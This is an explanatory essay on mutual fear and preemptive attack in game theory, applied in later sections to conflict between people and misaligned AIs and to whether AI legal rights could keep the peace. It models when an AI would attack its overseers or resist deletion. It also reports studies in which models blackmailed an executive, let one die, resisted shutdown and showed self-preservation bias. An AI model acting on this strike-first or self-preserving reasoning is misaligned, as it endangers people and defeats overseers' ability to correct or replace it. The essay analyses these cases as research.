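He then gave each side a known chance of attacking without good reason, through madness, a mistake or a motive that others had misjudged. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5. If the chance of an unreasoned attack is 20 per cent on each side, holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both sides should hold back, and each can see that the other should. Unreasoned attacks alone account for the remaining 36 per cent chance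 that at least one side attacks, so fear has not increased the risk.

If one side's chance of attacking rises to 51 per cent, the other does better to attack. The first side knows this and deliberately attacks too, because a simultaneous attack is better for it than being caught by surprise. War is then certain, whereas at 49 per cent both sides would choose to hold back. Schelling found the same all-or-nothing result when the sides took turns, although small chances add up over a long crisis. A 10 per cent chance of attack on each of seven turns gives a total chance of 52 per cent, which is enough to make whoever moves first attack at once.

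If the householder and the burglar know each other's basic chances and reason well, they therefore do not need to follow the regress. Either those chances are enough to justify shooting, or neither man needs to fear that the other will shoot in self-defence.

### Nerves and false alarms

Suppose two armed men might shoot each other out of nervousness, and each man's chance of shooting is 5 per cent plus half of the other man's chance. Each frightens the other until both chances reach 10 per cent, twice the original figure. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both reach 50 per cent. If each adds all of it, the fear grows until somebody shoots. In general, the chances level off when the fractions the two men add, multiplied together, come to less than 1.

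A government can act like a nervous person even if all its members are calm. Schelling imagined a committee whose members would each vote to attack at a different level of danger. The more dangerous the enemy looks, the more members vote to attack. If the result also depends on who happens to be absent, the chance of an attack rises gradually with the danger.

Warning systems can produce the same effect. Wilson describes the events that led Schelling to think about false alarms. By October 1957, the US Strategic Air Command was keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. After a warning, they would fly to a set point and continue only if they received a further order. In April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that Soviet bombers might also take off because of a false signal. The two fleets might then meet over the Arctic, and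 each would mistake the other for a real attack.

A warning system can miss an attack, or it can mistake a flock of birds for one. On a given budget, a country that wants to miss fewer attacks must accept more false alarms, and a false alarm may lead it to attack by mistake. Suppose a country would lose 50 cities if an attack caught it unprepared, 30 if it detected the attack in time, and ten if it started a war by mistake. Its system has two settings:

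- The calm setting detects 80 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a mistaken one.
- The sensitive setting detects 95 per cent of attacks and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a mistaken one.

The sensitive setting is better once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds about 12 per cent. Suppose two such countries, A and B, each have a 10 per cent chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to false alarms. On the calm setting, each has a total chance of about 11 per cent, so neither changes its system. Then a new government in A raises A's 10 per cent to 12, which brings its total to about 13. B responds by switching to the sensitive setting, which raises B's total to 14.5 per cent. That makes A switch as well, and A's total reaches 16.4 per cent. A two-point rise in A's chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to false alarms has made an attack by A more than five points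 more likely. It has also made an attack by B nearly four points more likely, although B's intentions have not changed.

In Schelling's version the settings vary continuously, and each side keeps adjusting to what it observes of the other. Whether the adjustments settle down depends on the same product of responses as in the case of nervousness. Wilson points out that neither side anticipates the other's adjustments, since each acts as if the other's setting will stay fixed. However, Schelling found that the settings where the adjustments stop are also an equilibrium when each side chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice.

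He also found an exception. An enemy with a more sensitive system is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake does the attacker more harm. If this effect is strong enough, a side's best response to the enemy's alert is to make its own system less sensitive.

### How a few hostile governments can frighten the rest

Schelling's all-or-nothing result assumes that each side knows the other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström dropped this assumption in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons, and each knows only how strong its own financial, political and moral reasons not to are. For some governments, these reasons are so weak that they would arm whatever the other did.

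*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) uses a simpler version, in which a government's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. Suppose the range is 0 to 100. A government that arms alone gains 5, and one that stays unarmed while the other arms loses 110. The 5 per cent of governments with costs below 5 always arm.

Any other government must allow for a 5 per cent chance that its rival is one of these hostile governments. Arming gives it a 95 per cent chance of gaining 5 and removes a 5 per cent chance of losing 110, so arming is worth 4.75 + 5.5 = 10.25. Governments with costs up to 10.25 therefore arm too. This raises the chance that a rival will arm to just over 10 per cent, so governments with costs up to 15.8 also arm. After fifteen such steps every government arms, although each thinks it 95 per cent likely that the other is not hostile. Each government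 can work through these steps by reasoning alone, so both can arm at once without either having seen a threat.

How far the fear spreads depends on how bad it is to be unarmed against an armed rival. In every row below, 5 per cent of governments are hostile, and a government gains 5 by arming when its rival does not.

| Loss from being unarmed against an armed rival | Share of governments that arm |
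|---|---|
| 60 | 11% |
| 80 | 20% |
| 90 | 33% |
| 99 | 83% |
| 110 | 100% |

A gap in the range of costs can also stop fear from spreading. If the loss is 110 but every government that isn't hostile has a cost of at least 20, none of them arms, since arming is worth only 10.25 to them. Fear spreads to everyone only if, at each level of danger, a little more danger would persuade some additional governments to arm. Baliga and Sjöström call their exact version of this requirement the multiplier condition. They also find that fear can't spread in this way if both sides know one government's preferences.

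*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when the losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to give way.

### When each side is slightly unsure of the other's view

Fear can cause war even if hostile governments are extremely rare. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model (*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, 2008), each side receives a very accurate private estimate of what peace is worth. The estimates differ slightly, so neither side knows exactly what the other believes.

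Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the value of attacking a peaceful opponent, W the value of a simultaneous attack and S the value of being attacked while peaceful. If both sides know all these values, peace is possible whenever V is at least F. S and W don't matter, because neither side expects an attack. With slightly different estimates, two equally armed sides can keep the peace only if

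V − F > W − S.

The left side is what a country loses by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the right side is what it saves by attacking an aggressive one. Each country keeps the peace only if its estimate is above some cut-off. A country whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off can't tell whether the other's is slightly higher or lower, so it has to treat the chance of attack as one half. The two amounts can therefore be compared directly. In Ellsberg's terms, peace lasts only if the threshold for attacking is above 50 per cent.

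More weapons can therefore make peace either safer or more fragile. Suppose V is 10:

| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Does peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| More, and useful for surprise | 7 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Enough to destroy both sides | −90 | −95 | −97 | 100 | 2 | Yes |

In the second row, attacking a peaceful neighbour is less attractive, but being caught by surprise is much worse. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest this may help explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

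They also find that peace can be easier to keep between unequal sides. If one side is far stronger, going first changes the result little, so neither has much reason to pre-empt. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make attacking it not worthwhile.

### What people do in the laboratory

The preemptive strike game tests whether fear alone can make people attack. Two strangers each receive some money and see a button on a screen. If neither presses it, both keep everything. Whoever presses first pays a small amount, and the other person loses a larger amount and can no longer strike. Nobody can gain money by pressing, so the only reasons to press are self-protection and spite.

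In *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), paired players each received 1,500 yen and a button. Pressing it cost 100 yen and took 1,000 yen from the other player. Almost half of the players attacked when both buttons worked. When only one player in each pair had a working button, one person in 26 used it, so nearly all of the attacks are explained by fear rather than spite.

Later experiments changed the stakes. If the chance of being attacked is above the threshold in the table below, pressing loses less money on average than waiting. This assumes that when both people press, each is equally likely to be first.

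| Experiment | Cost of attacking | Loss if attacked | Threshold | Players who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | almost half |
| Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), one person against another | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19.3% |

In the 2016 experiment, the fear of attack was justified. Half of the players attacked, and a player lost 325 yen on average by attacking and 500 by waiting. In the 2017 experiment, with 176 Japanese students, players who waited did better, losing about 97 yen on average compared with 139 for those who attacked. The thresholds alone don't explain the attack rates, since the 2016 players attacked about twice as often as the 2017 players despite having less reason to. The 2016 players had also rehearsed winning and losing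 and had five minutes to decide, but these experiments can't show which difference mattered.

Hostility towards outsiders seems to matter little. In the 2017 experiment, students grouped by their taste in paintings attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. Men attacked more often than women, at 30 per cent against 5 per cent. In *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?*, Kashihara and Shimizu had 1,153 Japanese participants play a related game and found no significant difference between those facing a Japanese opponent and those facing an immigrant. In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) used a group version of the game and found that a possible threat made people intensely fearful and hopeful but didn't change how they behaved.

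Mifune and colleagues tested 399 students, some alone and some in groups of three. Groups facing one person attacked about twice as often as players in any other arrangement. The researchers had expected players to attack more often when facing a group. The groups may have expected a lone opponent to be frightened and therefore likely to strike, as in Schelling's regress. They may also have attacked more because a group had three times as much money to lose. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

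These games resemble Wohlstetter's gun duel more than the later Cold War, because a successful first strike removes any chance of retaliation. The players were mostly students risking a few dollars in a single anonymous encounter, and those who attacked usually did so within a second. They couldn't talk to their opponents, inspect them or build a reputation. The results are good evidence that many people will pay to disarm a stranger who has no reason to attack them, but they don't show how often a government would do the same with millions of lives at stake.

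### Reducing the fear

Like Ellsberg, Schelling wanted weapons protected against a first strike. He added that a government whose weapons could survive one can wait to find out whether an alarm is false, so the United States should want Soviet retaliatory forces to be protected too.

Like Kent after him, he doubted that fewer weapons were always safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Under a treaty limiting each side to 200 missiles, a country could therefore gain the advantage by cheating slightly, while under a limit of 800 it would have to triple its force.

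Going on alert can give a country a limited amount of extra time. Bombers in the air are safe from an attack on their bases, but they have to land eventually. If the enemy waits for them to land, the country on alert may feel that it must attack before its pilots tire. Schelling suggested using the days on alert to negotiate emergency limits on both sides' forces. Governments would have to prepare the proposals in advance, since a crisis would leave too little time to work out what to demand and how to verify compliance.

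Talking can help when governments are unsure of each other's motives, even though a hostile government would also claim to be peaceful. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, unenforceable messages can still carry information. Each government calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to arm. The most peaceful governments say "dove", and so do the most hostile, who hope to catch a rival unarmed. Fairly tough governments say "hawk" because they mainly want to know what the other will do. If both say "hawk", both stay unarmed. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones stay unarmed and take the risk that the other was lying.

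In the earlier example, where the loss was 110 and every government armed, this raises the chance that both stay unarmed from zero to about 39 per cent. If only one government in a thousand were hostile, the chance would be about 82 per cent. If hostile governments are common, no message can make the others trust one another. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk of this kind can't solve problems caused by faulty warning systems, and doesn't help if the advantage of going first is so large that each side would attack even a peaceful opponent.

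The risk of conflict also depends on who communicates and how publicly. Baliga and Sjöström show that an extremist on one side can make both sides more aggressive with a public provocation, even when everyone knows what the extremist wants, because each side expects the other to respond aggressively. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) finds that private reassurances that require some sacrifice from the sender make conflict less likely to start, but that leaks can prolong a conflict by creating a public record of failed attempts at peace.

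In a crisis, a government may also have to prove what it says. Schelling distinguished inspections that catch a cheat from inspections that let an innocent country show its innocence. Catching a cheat is hard because the cheat hides the evidence, but a country wrongly suspected of launching an attack has every reason to help inspectors, if they are already there and can report quickly. Schelling therefore wanted any inspectors monitoring a nuclear test ban to have enough staff, transport and communications to help in a crisis as well. But inspectors who can show that missiles are still on the ground may also reveal the missiles' locations, which would make hidden missiles easier to destroy.

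Inspections can cause an attack that secrecy would have prevented. In an example based on Baliga and Sjöström, a small country faces a great power whose motives it doesn't know. A greedy great power would attack if it put the chance that the small country had nuclear weapons below 40 per cent, and a fearful one would attack if it put the chance above 60 per cent. If the small country keeps secret whether it has them, and the great power puts the chance at 50 per cent, neither a greedy nor a fearful power attacks. But a fearful power attacks if inspectors find weapons, and a greedy one attacks if they find none.

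## Mutual fear between an AI and its overseers

In Schelling's example, a householder and a burglar would both prefer that the burglar leave quietly, and each shoots only out of fear that the other will. An AI and its overseers may be in a worse position if each would gain by attacking even when it was sure the other would not attack. They would then fight even if neither feared the other.

Salib and Goldstein think present law puts people and misaligned AIs in that position. In their game, humanity and an AI each decide once, at the same time, whether to attack or leave the other alone:

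| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000 each | AI 5000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5000 | 3000 each |

The exact figures don't matter, but their order does. It rests on four assumptions:

- A successful attacker gains the resources that the loser would have used.
- Attacking is costly, because it takes weapons, damages things the attacker wants and risks a counterattack.
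- Attacking is better than being attacked without having attacked.
- A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

The model covers only moderately powerful AIs. Each side aims to disable the other permanently, since an opponent that recovered could retaliate. For example, an AI that killed one executive to prevent a shutdown would soon face a much larger group of people.

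Fear doesn't change either side's best choice in this game, because attacking is better whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5000 instead of 3000 if it holds back. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and Ellsberg's threshold for attacking is zero. Even if hotlines and inspections proved that both sides had peaceful intentions, each would still gain by attacking. Legal penalties would not deter the AI either, because it already expects people to delete it.

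### When fear decides

A small change to the payoffs makes fear of attack the only reason to attack. Suppose a lone attacker gets only 2500, perhaps because the war ruins much of what it wanted to seize. Each side now prefers peace if the other keeps it, so this is an assurance game. Attacking lowers a side's payoff by 500 if the other side stays peaceful and raises it by 1000 if the other side attacks. Each side therefore attacks only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above 500/1500, or one third.

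| Lone attacker's payoff | Chance of attack above which a side attacks |
|---|---|
| 5000 | 0% |
| 2900 | 9% |
| 2500 | 33% |
| 2000 | 50% |
| 1000 | 67% |

If a lone attacker gets 2900, peace is possible, but a faint suspicion of attack would end it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition for peace between sides with slightly different information is that neither would attack unless it thought the other more than 50 per cent likely to do so. To meet that condition, a lone attacker would have to get less than 2000.

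### Which game fits better

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, though they accept that an assurance game might fit instead. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but their choice isn't evidence that people and AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like a plausible model of an AI company's conflict with a misaligned AI. If the company leaves the AI alone, the AI can use the company's computers for its own goals. Shutting it down frees those computers for a better model. The company keeps that gain but bears only part of the risk that the AI retaliates, because everyone shares that risk. A government that took the whole risk into account would have more reason not to shut the AI down.

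For the AI, much depends on how far it needs people. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes Salib and Goldstein's payoffs to reflect economic ties. Its figures are illustrative, and imply these thresholds:

| Situation | Peace | AI attacks alone | People attack alone | Both attack | AI's threshold | People's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 3000 | 5000 | 5000 | 1000 | 0% | 0% |
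| Moderate ties | 3500 | 4000 | 3000 | 500 | 0% | 50% |
| Deep ties | 4000 | 3000 | 2000 | 500 | 67% | 80% |

When people and an AI depend on each other only moderately, people would keep the peace if they thought the AI would probably not attack. But the AI gains by attacking whatever people do, and people who realize this attack too. Peace becomes possible only when each side depends heavily on the other.

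The post also considers an AI and the company that made it. While the AI needs the company's computers and staff, its threshold is about 93 per cent. Once it has other sources of support, its payoff from attacking alone rises from 1500 to 5000 and the threshold drops to zero. A company that foresaw this would have a reason to act while the AI still depended on it.

An AI with only a small advantage still needs people to build its chips and keep its power on, so the assurance game seems to fit it better. The prisoner's dilemma would become more realistic as robots took over that work. But Salib and Goldstein count retraining and replacement as attacks, and companies routinely do both. Even in the assurance game, an AI could therefore put the chance that people will "attack" it near 100 per cent, above every threshold in these tables. Peace would then require companies to change that practice,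 or to make replacement less of a loss for the AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

War can also come from a failure to agree on terms. In the bargaining model that Goldstein uses, side A wins a war with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the disputed resources. Both sides prefer peace to war if A's share under peace is between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). This range always has width d. In Goldstein's example of an even fight that destroys a fifth of the resources, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

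This assumes that both sides agree on p. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, and people think the same of themselves. Each expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from war and demands at least that much, so their demands total at least 1.04, but there is only 1 to divide. No division is acceptable to both if their estimates of p differ by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points here.

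Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds in a war between people and AIs would be hard to judge. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning. There has been no such war to learn from, and the fighting might take place over computer networks, at speeds people can't follow. A biological weapon could devastate people without harming AIs.

Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about their chances of winning because they would analyse the evidence differently, though uncertainty alone need not make their estimates differ. People may also assume that an AI is a tool that can't resist, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. In the example, they would then demand 0.8, leaving 0.2 for an AI that thought the fight would be even and expected 0.4 from it. Each side would also have a reason to bluff, and the other would find the bluff hard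 to check.

Goldstein proposes better tests of military abilities, war games involving AIs, and more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. He also suggests designing AIs to analyse evidence more as humans do. Better measurement would narrow the disagreement, though it could also show people that an AI was still weak enough to attack safely.

### Growing AI power

Even with perfect information, a bargain can fail if one side is becoming stronger. Suppose people and an AI must divide one unit of resources in each of the next ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of each year's resources and give the rest to the winner. People would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on, after a jump in the AI's abilities.

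War now is worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 to people. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the AI could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so it would leave people no more than 0.44 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.44 = 4.96, so people do better by attacking now.

If people received 7 of the 10 units and the AI received 3, both would do better than by fighting this year, when the AI could expect only 1.6 units from a war. But people can't trust the AI to keep to those terms once it is stronger. The AI can foresee that people will therefore attack, which gives it a reason to strike first, even though its growing strength would otherwise be a reason to wait.

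The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the chance that people would win fell by five percentage points a year, there would be a division both sides could accept every year, because no single year's loss would be large enough to justify a war. Goldstein, citing later work by Fearon, notes that rational sides may be able to bargain through gradual shifts in power. But he worries that AI progress could be sudden, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and because AIs may increasingly improve other AIs.

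He therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving AIs. But that limit would be hard to negotiate, because any improvement would shift power towards the AI, while forbidding it would keep the AI from getting better at reaching its goals. If Salib is right that an AI would fear being displaced by its own improved successor, it might accept such a limit more readily than Goldstein expects.

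### Why a war might have no limits

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would spread once it began. Enemies often hold back during a war, for example by not using poison gas or not crossing a river. Schelling explained this with focal points, which are options so obvious that each side expects the other to settle on them without discussion. An island's shoreline can serve as a limit because any move beyond it is unmistakable, whereas with a line halfway across the island, each side could keep making small advances.

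Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as another assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore limit itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Most familiar limits on war depend on the two sides being alike. A government spares enemy cities partly because it has cities of its own to lose. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so people would have little to spare in return. Its data centres may also be in human cities, where an attack on them would kill residents.

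To create such limits, Goldstein suggests separating civilian AIs clearly from military ones, or giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that governments publish "price lists" for attacks. People might match each human city with a group of AI computers that they would destroy if the AI attacked the city. These measures would give both sides something to lose, but a separate territory would also help AIs organize and defend themselves. Goldstein's other proposals include making AIs so different from one another that they would struggle to act together.

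### Why a right not to be deleted is fragile

An AI might attack because it expects people to delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that, in their prisoner's dilemma, a law against deletion would prevent such an attack only under narrow conditions.

In this version of the game, the AI has a legal right not to be deleted, but people can still make it work almost entirely for them. When people exploit an obedient AI, it now gets 1500 instead of 0, and they get 3500 instead of 5000. The exploited AI does better to obey than to attack, which would give it 1000. People also do better to exploit an obedient AI than to leave it alone, which would give them 3000. The result is peace, but only while people exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it would attack, because it could then get 5000 instead of 3000.

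The arrangement also depends on how much a lone attacker originally gets. The law has to transfer more than 1000 from people to the AI, or the AI will rebel. It also has to leave people more than 3000, or they will stop exploiting the AI and become an easy target. Both conditions can hold only if the lone attacker's original payoff is more than 4000, so at 3999 no transfer works, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

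This objection is much weaker in an assurance game. In the version where a lone attacker gets 2500, if a law transfers 600 to an AI that people attack without provocation, the AI's threshold rises from 33 to 56 per cent. The human threshold rises to 52 per cent, because people now gain less by attacking. A right too weak to prevent war in Salib and Goldstein's game could therefore help a lot in this one, if the AI believed people would respect it.

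Salib and Goldstein doubt that it would. Every gain for the AI under such a law is a loss for people, so the more generous the law, the more tempted people would be to repeal it. They would be especially tempted if they expected the AI to become stronger, for the reason shown in the ten-year example.

### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. They have in mind ordinary trades rather than a contract not to fight, which no court would be able to enforce after one side had won a war. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Property rights would prevent the AI's owner from taking the computing time back, and the right to sue would discourage people from threatening to destroy the AI to get better terms.

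Unlike a ban on deletion, a trade can benefit both sides. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack. Any attack ends the trading, and the example assumes that neither side knows in advance which trade will be the last.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But discounting also limits the total value of the trades. If each trade is worth 3 and there is a 1 per cent chance after each one that trading will end, the whole series is worth only 3/0.01 = 300, however long it might last. For the series to be worth more than 5000, either that chance must be below 0.06 per cent or each trade must be worth more than 50. Salib and Goldstein stress that their figures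 are schematic, and real trades might be worth far more. An AI that expected people to replace it soon, or to repeal its rights, would still have little reason to value future trades.

Successful trade would also leave some reason for fear. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual attack is still possible. If future trade is worth 5001 to each side, a 0.1 per cent chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. That chance would have to be 50 per cent if trade is worth 6000, and 83 per cent if it is worth 10,000.

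This requires people to have something an AI wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better than people at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and could do her own taxes in half an hour, would still save money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its computers so that it could spend more of its computing power on primes. The argument works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to survive, but an AI that is short of energy has a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

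### Whether an AI could trust the promise

Rights do little to prevent an attack if the AI expects people to revoke them. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise made under threat.

However, they also reassure readers that granting AIs rights early would be safe, because people would unite to override those rights if an AI did something frightening. An AI could conclude from this that its rights are insecure, since it might lose them over another AI's misconduct. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out a related weakness in treating AIs like corporations, which a government can dissolve at its discretion. They suggest that peace in a life-or-death conflict may require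 rights that no government can revoke, but they don't propose such rights for present systems or recommend building AIs that would qualify for them.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist. This would give AIs a stronger assurance but remove much of their overseers' control. One objection is that a superintelligent AI might keep to such an agreement only at first. *Against Coercion* answers that AIs would also want the agreement as protection from one another. That reason would be weaker for an AI strong enough to defeat the others.

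AIs might be better than people at making believable promises. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes a hypothetical AI that changes its own code so that it can't harm people who leave it alone, then proves that it has done so. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which covers bargains between AIs, suggests that tools for examining their internal workings could help verify such commitments. People can't offer an AI the same kind of proof. Commitments can also cause fights. If one side commits to accepting no less than 50 per cent of what they are dividing and the other no less than 70, they can't reach an agreement.

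### Whether rights would speed a loss of control

An AI with money could buy computing power, influence or weapons, so rights meant to prevent a war could help it win one. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if a moderately powerful AI used its rights to become strong enough to attack without serious risk. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. Courts could fine an AI with property for breaking these rules, whereas a fine would not deter an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted.

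They still think rights would reduce the danger overall, because their model makes war almost certain without them. That near-certainty depends heavily on treating the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose humans would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 per cent chance after an AI had spent years growing rich. If war is certain without rights, granting them makes a human defeat less likely as long as they prevent war at least 56 per cent of the time. If the chance of war without rights is only 50 per cent, they must prevent it at least 78 per cent of the time. In an assurance game, where peace is possible without new rights, the case for granting them is weaker.

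Some critics worry less about war than about AI rights preventing people from switching AIs off. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman among these critics. They reply that American law already allows governments to restrict people's liberty for public safety, as in quarantine or detention before trial. A court could similarly allow overseers to suspend a dangerous AI if they saved its weights and current state and reviewed the decision regularly. This answers the legal objection, but an AI that expected to fail every review would have almost as much reason to resist suspension as deletion.

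People could also lose control without any attack. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) asks what would happen if a thousand AI companions inherited their owners' property and pooled it to buy an island or influence an election. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a more limited arrangement, in which AIs run corporations that people own. It acknowledges that these corporations could still gradually take power from people, and relies mainly on politics to prevent this. Human ownership also weakens an AI's incentive to keep the peace, because an owner has little reason to let the AI spend the corporation's money on goals the owner doesn't share.

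## How AI models behave under threat and in simulated crises

Researchers have tested AI models in two situations like those analysed so far. In some experiments, a model learns that people intend to replace it or shut it down. In others, models lead rival states through a simulated crisis. Almost none of the experimenters set out to measure use-it-or-lose-it pressure, but several recorded who attacked first, the models' stated reasons, and whether a deadline changed their choices.

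### Threats of replacement

Early tests were questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human ratings expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown.

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which each model worked as an agent for a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). In one test, a model tried to blackmail an executive into cancelling its shutdown.

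In the most extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by not reporting an emergency. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, reports that DeepSeek-R1 let the executive die in 94 per cent of runs, and that only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself called this scenario "highly improbable".

The two main triggers Anthropic identified were a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and what the company deploying it wanted. The second can occur without the first, so the threat of replacement can't explain all of the behaviour.

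The study also doesn't show that the threatened models were thinking about timing. In the act-or-wait model, an AI that is certain it will be removed should act if its chance of success now is greater than the value of being removed peacefully. Its chances later don't matter, because it expects to have been removed by then. A model that resists under those conditions may have made this calculation, or it may resist replacement whatever the odds.

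Palisade Research gave models a task and the means to prevent their own shutdown. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), rates of resistance reached 97 per cent even when the instructions forbade interference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested that the models were responding to conflicting instructions. The explicit ban makes simple confusion less likely, but a model that put the task above the ban would also resist shutdown, even if it had no drive to survive.

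In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for inconsistency. Each model judged 1,000 imaginary software upgrades twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The two systems' test scores were the same both times, and the replacement always scored slightly better on average. A model showed bias if it recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but installing the new one when it was the new one.

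Thirteen of the 23 models showed a bias against being replaced in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. It was weaker when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model and stronger when it described a competitor. An AI that expected a successor to share its goals would have less reason to resist replacement.

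However, the test can't distinguish a model that wants to survive from one that argues for whatever role it has, since both would reverse their position in the same way. More reasoning also reduced the bias, from 76.6 to 33.2 per cent between two versions of one Qwen model, which one would not expect if the models had worked out that they needed to survive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* also mentions work by Potter and colleagues in which models acted to preserve a different model, which a wish for self-preservation would not explain.

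### Models in charge of states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries interacting over 14 turns, with the same model running all eight. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. The models could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five sometimes escalated suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' explanations cited deterrence or the benefits of striking first.

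Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 longer games between pairs of newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), with each model leading a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. Sometimes the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

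Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks, and two of them were accidents that turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. Players in Powell's games keep the peace by making concessions, but no model in Payne's games ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though some models threatened it in more than 20 per cent.

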